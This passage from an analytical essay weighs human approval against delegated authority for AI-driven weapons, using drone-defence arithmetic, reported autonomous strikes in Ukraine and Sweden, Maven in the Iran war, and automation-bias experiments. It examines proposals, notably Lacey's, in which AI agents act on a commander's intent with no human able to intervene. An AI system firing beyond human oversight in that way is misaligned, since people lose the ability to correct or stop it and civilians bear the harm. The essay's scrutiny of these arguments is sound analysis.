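Supporters can concede that nobody will veto the first shot but argue that the supervisor can still stop later ones. If the machine starts firing at friendly drones, the supervisor can stop it after the second or third shot, and the machine's limits cap the damage until then. The Cipher Brief makes a similar concession. It recommends that armed forces drop blanket promises that people will "approve every shot" and instead state, for each type of mission, where people control the outcome, where they supervise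 systems faster than themselves, and the trade-offs in speed, survivability and escalation risk.

This reply is convincing when mistakes come one after another and no single mistake does much harm. But when the first wrong shot would be a disaster, such as shooting down an airliner, supervision adds very little protection, and safety depends almost entirely on whether the limits on area and target type keep the machine from firing at all.

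### Authority that a commander gives beforehand

Advocates of advance authority doubt that the supervisor's link to the weapon will survive. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the same September conference that American forces must assume that autonomous systems will hunt them and that opponents will jam them "across the spectrum". *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (Harper, 2026) reports that Caine also described drones in Ukraine that use computer vision to keep flying at a target after they lose GPS or contact with their operators. Scale AI concludes that machines without communications will have to act "off the loop", following rules and guidance that people programmed earlier.

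Jamming does not always require that much delegation. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that autonomous navigation raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. It also cites a CSIS finding that people still made all the attack decisions. An operator can choose a target while the link works and let software fly the last stretch without it. Advance authority is necessary only if the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, or if targets appear faster than people can choose them.

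Supporters also argue that a commander who sets conditions in advance is exercising judgement, and may do it better than a tired officer with a few seconds to decide. Armies already give people authority in advance, as when a commander declares weapons free. Officers also give their subordinates a "commander's intent", a statement of what an operation is meant to achieve, so that they can adapt when the plan no longer fits the situation or they lose contact.

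James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, extends this idea to a whole war in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, August 2026). He writes about fighting with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people. He argues that a force that keeps people in the loop, or even on it, will lose because a faster opponent will destroy it while it waits for human decisions.

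In Lacey's account, officers and AI systems would prepare the commander's intent together before the war, testing options in thousands of simulations. The document would probably run to tens of thousands of pages. Once the fighting began, agents at tactical, operational and strategic levels would make every decision within that intent. Suppose a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 drones attacking the first. A tactical agent could reassign some of the remaining 9,000. If the enemy destroyed most of the swarm, a higher-level agent could send drones from elsewhere. Higher agents could override lower ones, but no person would step in, and the commander would give the system no orders after the intent.

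This puts a heavy burden on the staff who write the document. Lacey points out that earlier war plans could leave many moral limits unstated because planners trusted human commanders to apply them. The AI agents he describes would pursue the intent "ruthlessly", with no moral or humane considerations except those the staff had written in. He therefore wants officers to understand war more deeply than their predecessors did, and to learn to state limits that a machine will not misread.

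Lacey supports his argument with a scenario and asks readers to judge whether it is plausible. He concedes that AGI systems may prove brittle and collapse when they meet something outside their training data. His main evidence on present speed is that AI-assisted targeting let US forces plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. But Mako writes that people make the final decision to engage in current US practice. If they did so in that campaign, the figure also shows how much faster a force can become while people still make that decision, although it doesn't measure how carefully they made it.

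### If opponents do not wait

The most urgent argument for advance authority is that opponents may take their own people out of the decision. Caine told the conference that advantage in a future fight would go to the side that could see, understand, decide and act first. Scale AI compares this to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for each of the other's. According to this argument, if one side lets its machines decide and the other waits for people, the slower side will keep responding to a situation that has already changed.

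Advocates point to both China and Russia. Scale AI says China is developing autonomous swarms and a "command brain" for battle planning, which together would leave American commanders less time to decide. Industry executives on the counter-drone panel that Barrett reported on also warned of fast, reckless enemy agents under less oversight. Hiatt expected people to be in the loop at first, later only to start it, and eventually to be outside it.

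Some evidence supports the claim about Russia. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report based on The New York Times. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), a peace campaigner's newsletter that draws on the same reporting, adds that the investigators found no antenna and no link to an operator. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the wreckage also held a small Nvidia computer with unencrypted object-recognition software. Ukraine is a party to the war, but physical remains are stronger evidence than a manufacturer's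 claim or a general's forecast.

The same case shows that an opponent who delegates may be fast without being accurate. According to Staples, the software had selected the station's propane tanks, and the drone missed them. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes footage of an earlier Russian attempt, from January 2024, in which a Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment. The technology has improved a good deal in the nearly three years since. Scale AI itself calls many Chinese systems immature and says that a brittle command culture holds them back.

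Opponents' speed is a good reason to be able to shoot quickly at whatever arrives, which supervised defence already allows. That speed justifies delegating attacks only if, as Lacey believes, the side that attacks faster wins before people can make a useful decision. Each side can reason this way about the other, which is one reason people worry about escalation.

Some of the delay that advocates complain about has little to do with firing. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), written for European readers, says that Russia could outpace NATO in the first 72 hours of a crisis, seizing ground before the allies agree on a response. It attributes the delay to causes including separate national networks, different levels of secrecy and slow staff work. Agents that compile a shared picture might help with all of these without any authority to fire, and the paper says that "the commander still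 decides".

### Writing the permission

A usable permission has to specify what triggers it, what the agent may attack, where, for how long and with how many shots, and what the agent does when it is unsure. At the air base, the commander might authorise the agent to fire on small drones inside the defended zone until six o'clock if the operations centre has been out of contact for a minute and at least five unidentified small drones have crossed the outer boundary. The agent may fire no more than sixty shots and must hold fire if its sensors disagree about a track. If contact returns, the permission ends and the supervisor takes over.

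Sensors can check nearly all of those conditions. A permission to strike back would be harder to write. The commander could list three suspected launch sites and allow the agent to hit one if radar traced several drones to it. But the commander would also want to know whether the drones came from the enemy, whether civilians were near the launcher and whether the strike was still worth making. Fixed rules cannot settle those questions, so the commander would be relying on the agent to interpret the conditions as well as to fire.

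Scale AI proposes "graded delegation by mission type". Machines could have wide freedom when an action is urgent, tightly bounded or largely reversible. Attacks on individuals, operations in cities and actions that could escalate a conflict would probably need a direct human decision, even if that slowed the response. Scale AI admits that the cases in between are difficult and does not say where the boundary should be. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the US Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with agents.

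### Tests in Ukraine and Sweden

The best-known report of machines killing on advance authority comes from Ukraine, whose government has not confirmed it. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a single test. He said ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which software searched a set area and attacked whatever targets it found. By his account, the drones had cut their communications, so nobody could call them back. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Mako places the test near the eastern town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024.

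The evidence that the drones killed anyone is indirect. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and saw what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". He concluded that the ten drones had killed the soldiers. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a summary of an Ars Technica article, notes that it is unclear how well the drones chose and hit targets compared with human pilots. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems and that people always made the key decisions.

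Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in the subject. According to another Small Wars Journal article, he makes drones, wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage, and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step. Kyiv's lack of confirmation is little evidence either way, because Ukraine officially fields no such weapons and would have reason to stay silent even if the test had happened.

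If the account is accurate, the permission was very crude. It limited the area but apparently not the type of target, so a wounded soldier, a medic or a Ukrainian patrol that had strayed into the area could have met the conditions.

A Swedish test in January 2026 used tighter limits. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) reports that a small BAE Systems drone running software from the Swedish company Scaleout flew over a test range and detected several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the button to begin. The TechRadar article that InternetUA summarises, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), stresses that the software relied on a map that a person had drawn. People therefore used their judgement to decide where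 the drone could operate and what it should look for.

A pilot stood by throughout but did not intervene, and the link to the drone stayed up, so the arrangement was closer to human-on-the-loop than to advance authority. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises autonomy that needs no continuous radio link, but this test cannot show how the drone would perform when cut off. BAE's press release about the event did not mention the strike. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) explains that NATO had selected Scaleout, a spin-off from the university, for one of its programmes, so "NATO-backed" should not be taken to mean that NATO endorsed the strike.

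Both tests concern software that recognises and ranks objects. Neither report describes an agent interpreting a commander's intent, reconciling it with new intelligence or deciding whether to strike back. The more ambitious versions of advance authority depend on those abilities.

### When the conditions no longer fit

The chief objection to advance authority is that the agent may fire after the reasons for the permission no longer apply. Suppose the air-base commander lists three launch sites on Monday, having checked that no civilians live near them. On Wednesday, families fleeing the fighting set up camp beside one. On Thursday, drones arrive from that site, the base loses its link, and the agent strikes. The strike met every written condition, but the commander would have refused it if anyone had been able to ask. An opponent who guessed the conditions could also create them at a place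 the agent should not strike. Scale AI says that China has developed a concept of "counter-AI warfare", which uses decoys and disguised signatures to mislead an enemy's software.

Advocates can reply that a battery cut off from its headquarters also acts on old orders, and nobody concludes that it should have had no authority to fire. The risk also shrinks if the permission expires quickly. Permission that a commander renews every few hours is unlikely to be badly out of date, at least for drones over the commander's own base. The permission can also require fresh evidence, such as a sensor check for civilians at a launch site within the ten minutes before the agent strikes it.

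For interceptions, these replies answer most of the objection, because what makes an incoming drone a threat changes little between the order and the shot. For counterattacks, they make the permission less useful in the situation it was meant for, when jamming has cut the agent off from other sensors. The more fresh evidence the agent must have, the more often it will then be unable to act.

Lacey would instead have planners explore so many possible turns of events that the system would rarely meet one they had not considered. He calls the resulting plan "a living document", but the updates he describes are for new equipment, new enemy capabilities and new methods of fighting. Once the war begins, the commander's intent is the last order, and the commander cannot renew or withdraw it. Lacey's version therefore gives up the most practical safeguard against outdated conditions, even though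 he expects the war to change every second.

### Who can intervene, and who can order a counterattack

In both arrangements the machine fires without a person approving each shot, so a single shot may look the same under either. They differ in how they treat a lost link. Under supervised defence, losing contact is a fault, and the machine's permission to fire should shrink or end. Under advance authority, the commander wrote the permission partly to cover that situation. Lacey would rule out intervention even when the link works, arguing that pausing the system for a person would let the enemy get ahead. Scale AI still wants commanders to be able to intervene when they need to.

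A commander could give an agent advance authority to shoot down drones but not to counterattack by striking the launch site. Scale AI leans that way when it reserves for people any actions that could cause escalation. The Cipher Brief similarly argues that people should remain "the real bottleneck" for slower decisions with political or ethical weight, which would cover most strikes on a launch site in another country.

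Lacey would let only people decide to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war. He would also let military systems defend themselves without authorisation if an enemy attacks first, since the decisive battles might be over before a president could act. In his scenario, agents launch massive attacks across enemy systems within seconds of the war's beginning. Lacey does not say who or what determines that the enemy has attacked. If a person does, the force has to wait, which is the delay he wants to remove. If software does, a false alarm could start a war that no person chose, which he wants to prevent. An advocate could avoid this by letting the agent only intercept until a person confirms that the attack is real, but the counterattack would then need human approval.

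## How much time does human approval cost?

The argument for delegation relies on the person being the slowest part of the defence. This is true against some attacks, depending on how long everything else takes. A rough calculation shows when approval becomes the bottleneck.

### The decision window

Suppose forty drones fly towards the air base together at 50 metres a second, and the radar first detects them 5 km away. All the inputs in this example are illustrative. The drones will arrive in 100 seconds. The defenders need 20 seconds to turn the detections into reliable tracks, and an interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach its target. What remains is the decision window, the time available for judgement:

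5,000 m ÷ 50 m/s − 20 s − 30 s = 50 s

An officer who takes 5 seconds to approve each shot can approve ten in the 50-second window, so the base needs four officers to cover all forty drones. If the drones fly in five groups of eight and the officer takes 10 seconds to approve fire on each group, one officer can just finish in time. Neither arrangement leaves time for a second shot if an interceptor misses. Reserving another 30 seconds for that shot would shrink the window to 20 seconds, and the base would then need ten officers to approve the shots one by one.

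An officer on the loop, who can veto shots, examines tracks no faster than an officer in the loop, who must approve them. One officer can still examine only ten of the forty tracks, and the machine fires at the other thirty unexamined, whereas it would hold fire on them if it needed approval. When there are too few people to examine every track, the choice between approval and a veto therefore determines whether the machine fires at the rest.

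A supervisor could examine ten tracks only if the machine delayed each shot until the last safe moment. If it fired as soon as it had a track, the supervisor would have only the interceptor's 30 seconds of flight, which is enough to examine six tracks. Even then, the review would help only if the hardware could abort an interceptor in flight.

Drones that arrive together are the hardest case. If the same forty drones arrived evenly over two and a half minutes, one officer could approve every shot, because the later drones would still be far away while the officer dealt with the earlier ones.

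### Seeing further or deciding faster

The next table shows how many officers the base would need to approve forty separate shots if the radar detected the drones sooner or later, or if the officers decided faster or more slowly.

| Detection range | Decision window | 2.5 seconds per approval | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 10 s | 10 officers | 20 | 40 |
| 5 km | 50 s | 2 | 4 | 8 |
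| 10 km | 150 s | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detection range matters more. Doubling it from 5 to 10 km triples the number of drones that one officer can clear, from ten to thirty, while halving the approval time only doubles it. The reason is that tracking and interceptor flight take up the same 50 seconds at either range, so each extra kilometre adds 20 seconds that the officers can spend entirely on deciding. There is also little room to speed up the officers, since 2.5 seconds is only half the minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. (How accurate hurried approvals are is a separate question.)

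A shorter detection range is just as damaging. At 3 km the window is 10 seconds, and the base would need twenty officers working at the original pace. Here the supporters of delegation are right that no realistic staff could approve each shot. At 2.5 km there is no window, and a machine that decided instantly would only just hit the drones before they arrived. The same is true at 5 km if the drones fly at 100 metres a second. Delegation therefore helps most in a fairly narrow band of ranges, where the defenders detect the drones early enough to shoot them down but too late for people to approve each shot. Small, low-flying drones often fall within that band because radar tends to detect them late.

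### Planned strikes

In a planned strike on a building, human approval may account for little of the total time. Suppose it takes 60 minutes to go from finding the target to hitting it, including 5 minutes for a commander's approval. Removing the approval would save at most 5 minutes, or about 8%. Halving the time for everything else would save 27.5 minutes, or about 46%, and the commander would still decide whether to strike.

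The general rule is that speeding up one step cannot save more than that step's share of the total. If approval takes up a share *s* of the chain and becomes *k* times faster, the chain shortens by

*s* × (1 − 1/*k*),

which approaches *s* as *k* grows but never exceeds it. Computer engineers call a version of this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole program. The rule assumes that the steps follow one another. If a lawyer can review a target while the aircraft is already on its way, removing the review saves even less.

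The same rule explains why people have begun to complain about approval. If software cut the other 55 minutes to 5, the commander's 5 minutes would make up half of the chain. Removing the commander would then look like the obvious next improvement, even though the commander would be no slower than before. In the swarm example, approval already takes half of the 100 seconds.

Some military chains take far longer than an hour. The American cycle for planning air sorties needs 72 hours of lead time to choose targets, match weapons to them and assign aircraft and crews (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). If approvals took an hour of that, removing them would shorten the cycle by 1.4%. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could shorten it a great deal, but the main obstacle they found was access to data, much of which sits in slides and spreadsheets that individual units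 keep in their own formats.

Human approval can take very little of the time, even when the whole strike process is fast. According to The Spectator's review of Katrina Manson's book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, one mouse click was enough to approve a strike. In Ukraine, a Russian missile launcher was destroyed 18 minutes after someone spotted it. The approver may have thought for some time before clicking, but that seems unlikely to have taken most of those 18 minutes.

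### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measurement of AI targeting is of staff numbers rather than time. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-response force, used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that collects data from many sensors, picks out possible targets and passes each strike request through the chain of command. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

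Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. They did not run a controlled test, and they compared a unit on exercise with one at war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the same research as evidence that the time needed to target accurately fell a hundredfold. But Probasco compared the sizes of the two units' staffs and described their performance as equal.

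The saving came from the work around the approval. Without Maven, the corps' artillery staff had no easy access to satellite images and collected data, sought permission and matched weapons to targets by hand. Maven highlighted objects for analysts to review and passed the request from analysts to decision-makers and then to firing units. The chain of command still approved each strike. The one time figure comes from an early exercise in the same series, in which AI cut decision-making from as long as five hours to one hour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That compares the new time with the longest of the old times.

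Army leaders then set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. A single approver would have 3.6 seconds for each. If all twenty people in the cell did nothing but approve and dismiss targets, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. People would be the bottleneck at that pace, but only because commanders had chosen it.

### Maven in the Iran war

The 2026 war against Iran tested Maven on a much larger scale. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander, called this nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). In a sworn declaration cited by Task & Purpose, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said AI helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. *More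 than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a total of 13,000 after 38 days.

The pace therefore fell to about 325 targets a day after the first day. Planners had probably prepared and approved much of the opening list before the war, so the drop does not show that approvers could easily have handled 1,000 a day. It does suggest that software was not limiting the pace. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said he had left a system able to strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising an excerpt from Manson's book, gives a figure of 5,000 a day after developers added language models to Maven. That is about fifteen times the average in Iran, so it is probably the number of targets the system could process rather than the number US forces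 hit.

By July the campaign was running out of targets, and faster approval would not have helped with that. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites reporting that Cooper had told Washington the target list was mostly exhausted.

Most accounts of the war attribute the time saved to the handling of information:

- Cooper said AI turned processes that had taken hours or days into seconds, but that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, according to DefenseScoop. Kahn and colleagues put the new time at minutes.
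- Stanley said Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems, between which people had moved detections by hand.
- An Air Force general said AI had cut the time for threat warnings to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to 2 or 3 seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* repeats this figure, which involves no decision to fire at all.

A US Army officer who works with AI likewise writes in *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026) that analysts still verified the intelligence, legal teams reviewed it and commanders made the decision. He rejects the claim that people approved strikes in seconds without meaningful review. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small". Neither gives a figure for review time. Some of the speed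 may therefore have come from shorter reviews, which would be a drawback as well as a gain. A US strike did hit a school on the first day of the campaign.

Careful review would not have needed an enormous staff. If each target takes an approver 5 minutes, the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day would take 28 hours of work, which two officers on duty at all times could manage. At 5,000 a day, it would take eighteen. Lyngaas reports that as the military gathered more data, it needed more people to review and approve targets. But a force cannot add senior commanders as easily as analysts, so it would have to delegate approval to lower-ranking officers.

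Human analysis may cause more delay than human approval. Paul Damchik, an adviser on Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automatic target recognition had taken a huge burden off analysts, but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). Software can quickly find a vehicle in an image, but a person still has to work out what it is doing there and whether it matters.

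### The Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has measured the speed of recommendations more directly. In its DASH experiments, software developers spend about two weeks building tools with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The first three experiments, all in 2025, each covered one kind of decision: what action to take against a target, which weapon to use, and how to plan a full attack. The figures below come from official releases: Henley (2025), *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, for DASH 1; the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) for DASH 2; and Henley (2026), *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, for DASH 3.

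| Experiment | Software teams | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | 5 | Average decision time fell seven-fold | Three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2 | 7 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as people produced | Accuracy on par with people's, though one tool's recommendations were only 70% valid |
| DASH 3 | 7 | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | No figure | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of people's |

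These are large gains, but the releases leave out how many operators took part and how much their results varied. In DASH 1, the battle managers worked through a scenario without help before facing similar ones with the new tools, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The DASH 3 release compares the best tool with typical human performance. Still, if fewer than half of the human plans were viable, an unaided staff is a poor benchmark for safety.

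Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a less flattering account of DASH 2, in which some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said that AI produced ten plans in about 8 seconds while people produced three in about 16 minutes, making the AI roughly 400 times faster per plan. But the AI's errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, and Claude concluded that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. He blamed the errors on the two-week development period and expected later versions to make fewer.

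If an officer spent one minute checking each of the ten plans, the AI and the officer together would need just over 10 minutes. That would save about 37% of the original 16 minutes and give the officer more plans to choose from, which is useful but far less than a 400-fold gain. In DASH 2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody could check them all, so the software would also have to choose which ones to show.

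A later experiment joined the three kinds of tool into one process. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes an Air Force captain whose team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six in that time with the software. This is one participant's account after a week of practice, but a five- or six-fold gain over a whole task is more plausible than the figures for a single step. The battle managers were preparing options for a commander, and the Air Force colonel in charge of the programme pointed out that they often lacked the authority to carry out those options themselves.

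*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's official account of the most recent DASH, describes harder scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed partway through, but gives no figures for speed or errors.

All of these gains came from producing recommendations faster. None of the experiments compared the same process with and without required approval, so they don't measure how much time removing it would save. They do show that software also takes time. A tool that needed 10 seconds to recommend a weapon would use up a fifth of the 50-second window in the swarm example, and a planning tool that took nearly a minute would finish too late. Dedicated air-defence software reacts much faster than these prototypes, but an agent that reads reports and compares options might not.

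### What else limits a defence against drones

Sensors come first because they determine how much time the defenders have. A radar or acoustic sensor placed 5 km further out along the drones' route would add 100 seconds, as much as doubling the radar's range in the example. The extra time would help whether a person or a machine made the decision, but the defenders would need to cover every likely route.

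The base can also run out of interceptors before the officers run out of time to approve shots. Suppose it has 24 ready to fire, and each hits its target 80% of the time. Even with instant approval, the defenders would expect to shoot down about 19 of the forty drones. Three officers could approve 30 shots in the window, more than the base can fire, so adding a fourth officer or a machine would not help shoot down more drones. The officers could make better use of the time by choosing which 24 drones to shoot at, perhaps those heading for the fuel store or the barracks.

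Supply can limit offensive strikes in the same way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units which choose targets faster will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. Stanley raised a similar concern about Iran, asking whether American supply chains could sustain that pace for months or years.

Unlike a human approver, an agent would need secure computing power. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the conference Harper covered that secure computing was one of the department's biggest challenges, partly because the department needs computers close to the fighting. A base that relied on a distant data centre could lose its agent as soon as an attacker cut the link.

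Getting permission can take longer than any of these steps. In a November 2026 memo, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told officials to record every delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the memo is also meant to speed up the department's slow approvals for buying and fielding such weapons. An agent that can decide in a fraction of a second doesn't help a unit that is still waiting for its jammer, or for permission to switch it on. The memo may also encourage officials to approve requests, because they must report the risk of refusing a request but apparently not the risk of granting one.

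Commanders could remove some of this delay by delegating to people instead of AI agents. Suppose the crew at the air base must call a sector headquarters before firing, and the call takes 40 of the 50 seconds. The officer at the console then has 10 seconds to approve shots, enough for two. If the sector commander had given the crew engagement authority the day before, the officer could approve ten, and a person would still decide on each one.

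## Do people check what the machine recommends?

An officer who approves ten shots in 50 seconds protects friendly aircraft only if they would refuse a wrong one. The staffing figures for the air base were based on the assumption that officers would. Psychologists have studied how people respond to machine advice since the 1990s, and several teams have now run experiments with soldiers and officer cadets. Their results do not support the common claim that people approve whatever a machine recommends. But participants mostly judged one case at a time, in conditions much easier than a swarm attack.

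### Following bad advice and missing what nobody flagged

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the machine raises no alert and the person does nothing. For example, software at the air base might misclassify an attacker as a bird and filter it out, so nobody looks at the raw radar picture. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected their combat system's correct reading of an airliner in 1988.

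The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term automation bias, ran a simulated flight experiment with Mark Burdick in 1999. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. They monitored the flight less well than participants without the aid, missing events it did not report and following its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

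Errors may also depend on whether the person has to approve a shot or can only veto it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equal. This bias could lead an officer who must approve each shot to let attackers through, and a supervisor who has only a veto to let wrong shots go ahead. None of the military experiments below compared approval with a veto, although much of the dispute over delegation is about that difference.

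### Why people check an accurate machine less

In a 2016 research review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a machine whose accuracy stayed very high than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because someone who has checked two hundred correct recommendations has learned that checking rarely reveals a mistake.

Officers may check a machine less carefully as it becomes more accurate, which can cancel out the improvement. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations to fire, 90% of them correct, and officers catch 60% of the mistakes. Of the 100 wrong recommendations, 40 get through. If accuracy then rises to 95% but the officers relax and catch only 20% of the mistakes, 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations get through, the same number as before. At 99% accuracy, with officers still catching 20%, only 8 get through,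 so the number of wrong shots can fall even as automation bias gets worse.

Officers also reject some correct recommendations. If they wrongly reject 2% of the 990 correct ones from the 99% accurate machine, they hold back about 20 good shots in order to stop 2 bad ones. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its mistakes that officers catch, and *r* the share of correct recommendations that they reject. As before, *W* is the harm of a wrong shot and *M* the harm of letting an attacker through. Human review then does more good than harm if

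(1 − *a*) × *c* × *W* > *a* × *r* × *M*.

With these illustrative numbers, review is worthwhile only if a wrong shot is at least about ten times as bad as a missed attacker. A wrong shot at small drones over an empty field would not meet that threshold, but one at a building that may have families inside easily could.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a survey experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. Horowitz and Kahn compared the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence. Few participants knew much about AI, however, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about it correctly.

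Kahn and Horowitz, now with Laura Resnick Samotin, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The experiment worked like this:

1. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five images with no time limit.
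2. They then identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The last five were harder, and some of these images hid one of the three features completely.
3. After each answer, an AI system or a human analyst usually offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random. A note described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing.
4. Participants saw their first answer again and could keep or change it.

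The main results cover only the five easier aircraft, because participants could check advice about those against the guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. It predicted higher rates, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The two pairs of figures are consistent but have different denominators.

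| | Times participants followed wrong AI advice | Share of all easy trials with AI advice | Share of trials with wrong AI advice (estimate) | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 20 | 3.9% of 516 | 7.8% of about 258 | 8.3% |
| Civilians | 143 | 9.0% of 1,592 | 18.0% of about 796 | 18.2% |

The lower figures are shares of all easy trials in which an AI gave advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. The higher figures come from the model, which used only trials with wrong advice. The AI was wrong about half the time, so leaving out the trials with right advice roughly doubles the rate. The higher figures better measure how often wrong advice misleads people, which was about one time in twelve for cadets and nearly one in five for civilians.

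These figures understate how easily the AI changed people's minds, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI gave the same one. In the practice trials, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians only 52%, barely better than chance. If they were as accurate in the easy trials as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 10% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the civilians'. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so the civilians' deference may have been reasonable. Skill may not explain the whole gap, though, because the difference remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores.

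The reported figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials (229 of 516) and civilians in 45.1% (718 of 1,592), and conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But the AI gave correct advice in only about 258 of the cadet trials and 796 of the civilian ones. If every trial in the count were a real rejection, the participants' first answers must have been wrong in about nine out of ten of those trials, which is not credible for cadets who had got 77% right in practice. The count probably includes everyone who kept their first answer, and therefore many people who already agreed with the AI.

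The practice scores allow a rough correction. They suggest that about 199 of the 258 cadet answers would have been right from the start. That leaves 59 mistakes the AI could have corrected, and cadets would have rejected its advice in about 30 of them. Civilians would have rejected it in about 304 of 382. The study's supplement does not break the trials down by first answer, so the true numbers could be quite different, and they would be lower if people did better in the easy trials than in practice. On these estimates, cadets rejected good advice only somewhat more often than they followed bad advice, 30 times against 20. They would also be less averse to the AI's advice than civilians, as Kahn and colleagues had predicted before concluding that their prediction was wrong.

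Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the note described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it described testing as still under way. The description made almost no difference to civilians, and neither group responded very differently to an AI and a human analyst. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-judged trust. Relying on such descriptions is a good habit if they are honest, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so a manufacturer who exaggerated its testing could probably mislead the cadets too.

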